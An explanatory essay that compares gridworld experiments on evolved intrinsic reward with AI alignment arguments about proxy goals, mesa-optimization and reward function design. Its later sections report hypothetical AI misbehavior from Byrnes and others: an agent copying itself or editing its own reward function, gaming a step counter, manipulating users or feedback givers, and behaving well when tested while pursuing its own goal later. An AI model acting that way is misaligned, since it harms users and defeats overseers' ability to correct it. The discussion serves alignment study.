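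The 2009 experiments do not fit this description well. Singh and colleagues call the reward connected with water extrinsic and the reward for opening boxes intrinsic, but by Barto's measure drinking is the more intrinsic of the two. Neither drinking nor opening a box raises fitness by itself. When closed boxes always hold food, an agent that opens one can always eat in the next step. An agent that drinks must still walk at least five steps to the food. Since it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step, its chance of arriving in time to eat is at most 0.9⁵, or 59 percent.

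The labels make more sense when the boxes stay empty for 10,000 steps, because opening them then brings a benefit only much later. But the labels seem to come mainly from what drinking and handling objects mean to real animals. The experiments support the claim that the two kinds of reward need no separate machinery, since both are values in the same table. They provide less support for the idea that people distinguish the two by directness.

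Barto also suggests why curiosity and surprise depend so much on an animal's memory and expectations. Evolved rewards have to rely on things that stay the same for many generations, and an animal's internal machinery changes less than its surroundings. The worm agent's reward fits this idea because it depends on a record of the agent's own actions, not on any particular corridor.

### Features chosen by hand, and other possible origins

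The most obvious objection is that Singh and colleagues built play and exploration into the experiments. They chose the box and recency features with such behavior in mind, and they designed worlds in which it was useful.

They do not answer this objection directly, but they say that they aimed to demonstrate the framework. They also describe recency as information that the agent's internal environment provides, which implies that evolution would have similar signals to use. This does not explain how animals came to have such signals. Zheng and colleagues' recurrent network answers the objection better, because it learned to reward exploration without a recency feature. Researchers still designed those worlds, so the results show that play can be useful under certain conditions but not how common these conditions are in nature.

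Singh and colleagues write that their framework and results "explain why evolution would give exploration, manipulation, play, etc. positive hedonic valence". The simulations show only that such rewards could have spread because they improve learning, not that they did. Play might instead have spread because it builds muscle, or it might be a side effect of rewards that evolved for something else.

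Singh and colleagues say in a footnote that their framework is not a theory of reinforcement learning in animals. Barto adds that reward is only one component of motivation and that a single principle is unlikely to explain all intrinsic motivation.

Only evidence from animals could settle the question. For example, if play evolved as practice, young animals that researchers keep from playing should later be worse at the skills they would have practiced, even if they get as much physical exercise as others. The phrase "hedonic valence" is also a problem because it refers to pleasure, while reward in these simulations is only a number used for learning or planning. Barto points out that the standard theory of reinforcement learning does not deal with feelings.

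### The argument in AI alignment

The argument about AI systems has a similar structure.

1. Developers train or select a learning system by an outer score.
2. The resulting system pursues a goal of its own.
3. That goal is a proxy for the score, something that went along with high scores during training.
4. When the world changes, the proxy and the score come apart, and the system keeps pursuing the proxy.

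Hubinger and colleagues introduced some of the standard terms for this problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They call the training process the base optimizer, and they call a neural network it produces a mesa-optimizer if the network itself runs an optimization algorithm. Inner alignment is the problem of giving the mesa-optimizer the intended objective. They also warn that a system can serve a purpose well without pursuing any goal. For example, training makes an image classifier accurate, but the classifier generally does no optimizing of its own.

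In the gridworlds, the search for a reward function resembles the base optimizer, and the agent resembles a mesa-optimizer. But researchers wrote the agent's algorithm and its reward function into the program, so the experiments can't show whether training tends to produce systems with goals.

They also avoid the problem of finding out what the goal is. The worm agent's program lists its weights, 0.147 on being satiated and 0.989 on neglected actions. Someone who only watched the agent check each corridor and eat what it found might reasonably conclude that it wanted worms. With a trained network, behavior is often the main evidence of the goal, and several different goals may explain it equally well.

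The experiments can test the claim about proxies for agents that do pursue a goal. In one respect, their results are stronger than the argument needs. Thorough searches selected proxies because agents rewarded for them scored higher than agents rewarded for the score itself, so the proxies were not mistakes that a more thorough search would eliminate.

The advantage of a proxy reward depended on the agent's limits, however. A planner that could see the worm and look eight steps ahead gained nothing from one. Selection may therefore favor proxies less strongly in a more capable system, but it would not necessarily remove them, because a capable agent can get the best possible score in its training world with several different reward functions, and the score can't be used to choose between them.

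None of the original experiments changed the rules of the world after the search, although Sorg and colleagues' model-error reward carried over between two similar worlds. The two examples below are thought experiments based on the published reward values, and nobody has run them.

### If the food stayed in one place

If a worm always reappeared immediately at the end of the same corridor, an agent could eat at every step by staying there. If the agent with the best reward function from the original world did this, it would always be satiated, which earns 0.147 per step. It would get nothing for recency, because it would be repeating the action it had just taken.

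Now suppose it paced back and forth between two squares. It would have made each move two steps earlier, so each would earn

$$0.989\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\approx 0.49$$

Pacing earns more than three times as much reward as eating, and touring all three corridors earns even more, at 0.927 per move, so the agent would leave the food.

It would not starve, because eating also becomes attractive again when the agent has not done it for a while. If it ate twice each time its 16-move tour passed the food, it would get two meals every 18 steps, or about 1,100 in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. An agent with the fitness-based reward would wander until its first meal, which would probably take a few hundred steps, and then eat at nearly every step. It would get more than 9,000 meals, so the fitness-based reward would do better than the other one, the reverse of the result in the original world.

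Including the new world in the search would probably not solve the problem. Staying would be more rewarding than touring only if the weight on being satiated were at least about as large as the weight on recency. But by the rough calculation for the original world, equal weights would make the agent there turn back toward a place where it had just eaten the only worm. No combination of these two features seems to work well in both worlds, so the designer would need a different feature or a better agent.

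### If thirst no longer blocked eating

In the hungry-thirsty world, an agent needs water only because it cannot eat while thirsty. If that rule were removed, an agent with the winning reward function could stay at the food, eat while thirsty, and earn 1.0 at every step. It would have no reason to look for water, because drinking would interrupt its meals and then reduce the reward for eating to 0.5. By staying at the food, it would also achieve the highest possible fitness.

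The higher reward for eating while thirsty may be partly an accident. In the original world, an agent was fed and thirsty only when it became thirsty on the same step as it ate, which happened in about one meal in ten. The search therefore had less evidence about this reward than about the reward for an ordinary meal.

But the agent would still stay at the food if the values 1.0 and 0.5 were swapped. When water is five steps away, a round trip takes 11 steps, including one to drink, so the agent would miss 5.5 in rewards for eating. On average, it would then have fewer than six steps at the food before it became thirsty again, and an extra 0.5 for each would add up to less than 3.

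The two proxies differ in how much reward an agent can collect from them without eating. Thirst lowers a hungry agent's reward by only 0.04 per step, while eating earns at least 0.5, so avoiding thirst is worthwhile mainly when it leads to food. The worm agent can collect 0.927 per step without eating, far more than the 0.147 it gets for being satiated. A proxy reward is more likely to cause harm when an agent can collect a lot of it while ignoring fitness.

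In Bailey's experiment with useless coins, every population with fixed reward weights died out as the coins multiplied. This is evidence that a fixed proxy can become fatal, but not that selection would have produced the proxy, because Bailey set the initial reward for coins by hand.

An agent that had already lived in the original world could make a different kind of mistake. Its Q table would still direct it to water whenever it was thirsty, until it happened to try eating while thirsty and its values adjusted. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on reinforcement learning, uses the term "inner misalignment" for a gap between an agent's learned values and its reward function. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he argues that a more capable agent might not get the chance to correct such a mistake. If its learned values favored a plan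 to copy itself to other computers or edit its own reward function, an update after it had carried out the plan would come too late.

Byrnes uses "outer misalignment" for cases where the reward function favors behavior that the programmer does not want. By that definition, the worm agent that leaves its food is outer-misaligned. If a neural network had learned the same preference in training, Hubinger and colleagues would call this a failure of inner alignment. The same result can therefore have either name, depending on whether the reward function was programmed or learned.

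### Searching for safe reward functions

Sorg and colleagues consider the gap between an agent's goal and its designer's goal useful. Barto acknowledges that intrinsically motivated machines bring to mind science-fiction warnings about autonomous robots. But he argues that society already depends on largely autonomous systems that lack competence, such as the power grid, and that carefully designed motivations could make them more reliable.

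*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), a preprint by David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposes a similar arrangement for much more capable agents. The reward function combines measurements from the world according to what the user wants. If someone asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and number of steps. The user's satisfaction then adjusts the combination. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimization, and it has the same structure as the search in the gridworlds, with user feedback in place of fitness. Silver has said that an agent that began to cause people distress would receive that feedback and change course, but also that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

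Byrnes thinks the plan would fail. An agent with the fitness reward could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise. If its reward depended on signs of human happiness, it could manipulate people into showing them. Byrnes imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable weights and calls the possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit". His central objection is that searching does not help if every candidate is bad.

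The objection is logically sound, because a search can't find a reward function better than the best one in its set. In the worm world, for example, no pair of weights on the two features seems to suit both moving and stationary food. But this doesn't show that every candidate in Silver and Sutton's proposal would be dangerous. Byrnes supports that claim with examples of how an agent could exploit particular rewards, which are persuasive for simple measurements but don't prove it for every possible combination.

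Bailey's results give some support to adjusting rewards through feedback, because many populations survived the coins when mothers' experience could revise the reward weights. But the weight for coins could be set to a harmless value, and the agents could not interfere with the process that revised it. A capable agent might be able to influence the people who give it feedback.

An agent that could anticipate correction might also interfere with the search itself. In a gridworld, researchers can run a bad reward function for a full lifetime, record its low score and move on. Byrnes argues that this cycle of training an agent, watching it and correcting it works well today but would break down with an agent that could anticipate the correction. Such an agent could behave well during the test and pursue its own goal later. These experiments did not test the fitness scores against an agent that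 was trying to deceive the experimenter.

In a comment on Byrnes's post *Reward Function Design: a starter pack*, one reader defends an approach based on risk aversion as safe by design. The reader says that its reward is simple to verify and can be proved to rank policies in the same order as the designers' preferences. Such a proof would rule out rewards that favor the wrong behavior, but an agent might still fail to learn the right behavior. The fitness-based reward in the worm world also ranked lifetimes correctly, and agents using it still got stuck.

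A commenter on another of Byrnes's posts, *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, doubts that any single reward would be enough. The commenter argues that strongly optimizing one number in an open-ended world tends to produce extreme behavior, so developers would also need other safeguards, such as limits on what the agent can do and ways to examine its internal workings.

Byrnes is more hopeful than this about reward functions. He believes that a safe one probably exists, though nobody knows what it is. He studies the human brain because its innate rewards lead to compassion and respect for norms, at least in many people. In the same post, he illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. The penalty can apply only to detected lies, so in practice it penalizes getting caught. To search for a reward that favors honesty itself, a designer would first need a feature that distinguishes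 honesty from undetected lying.
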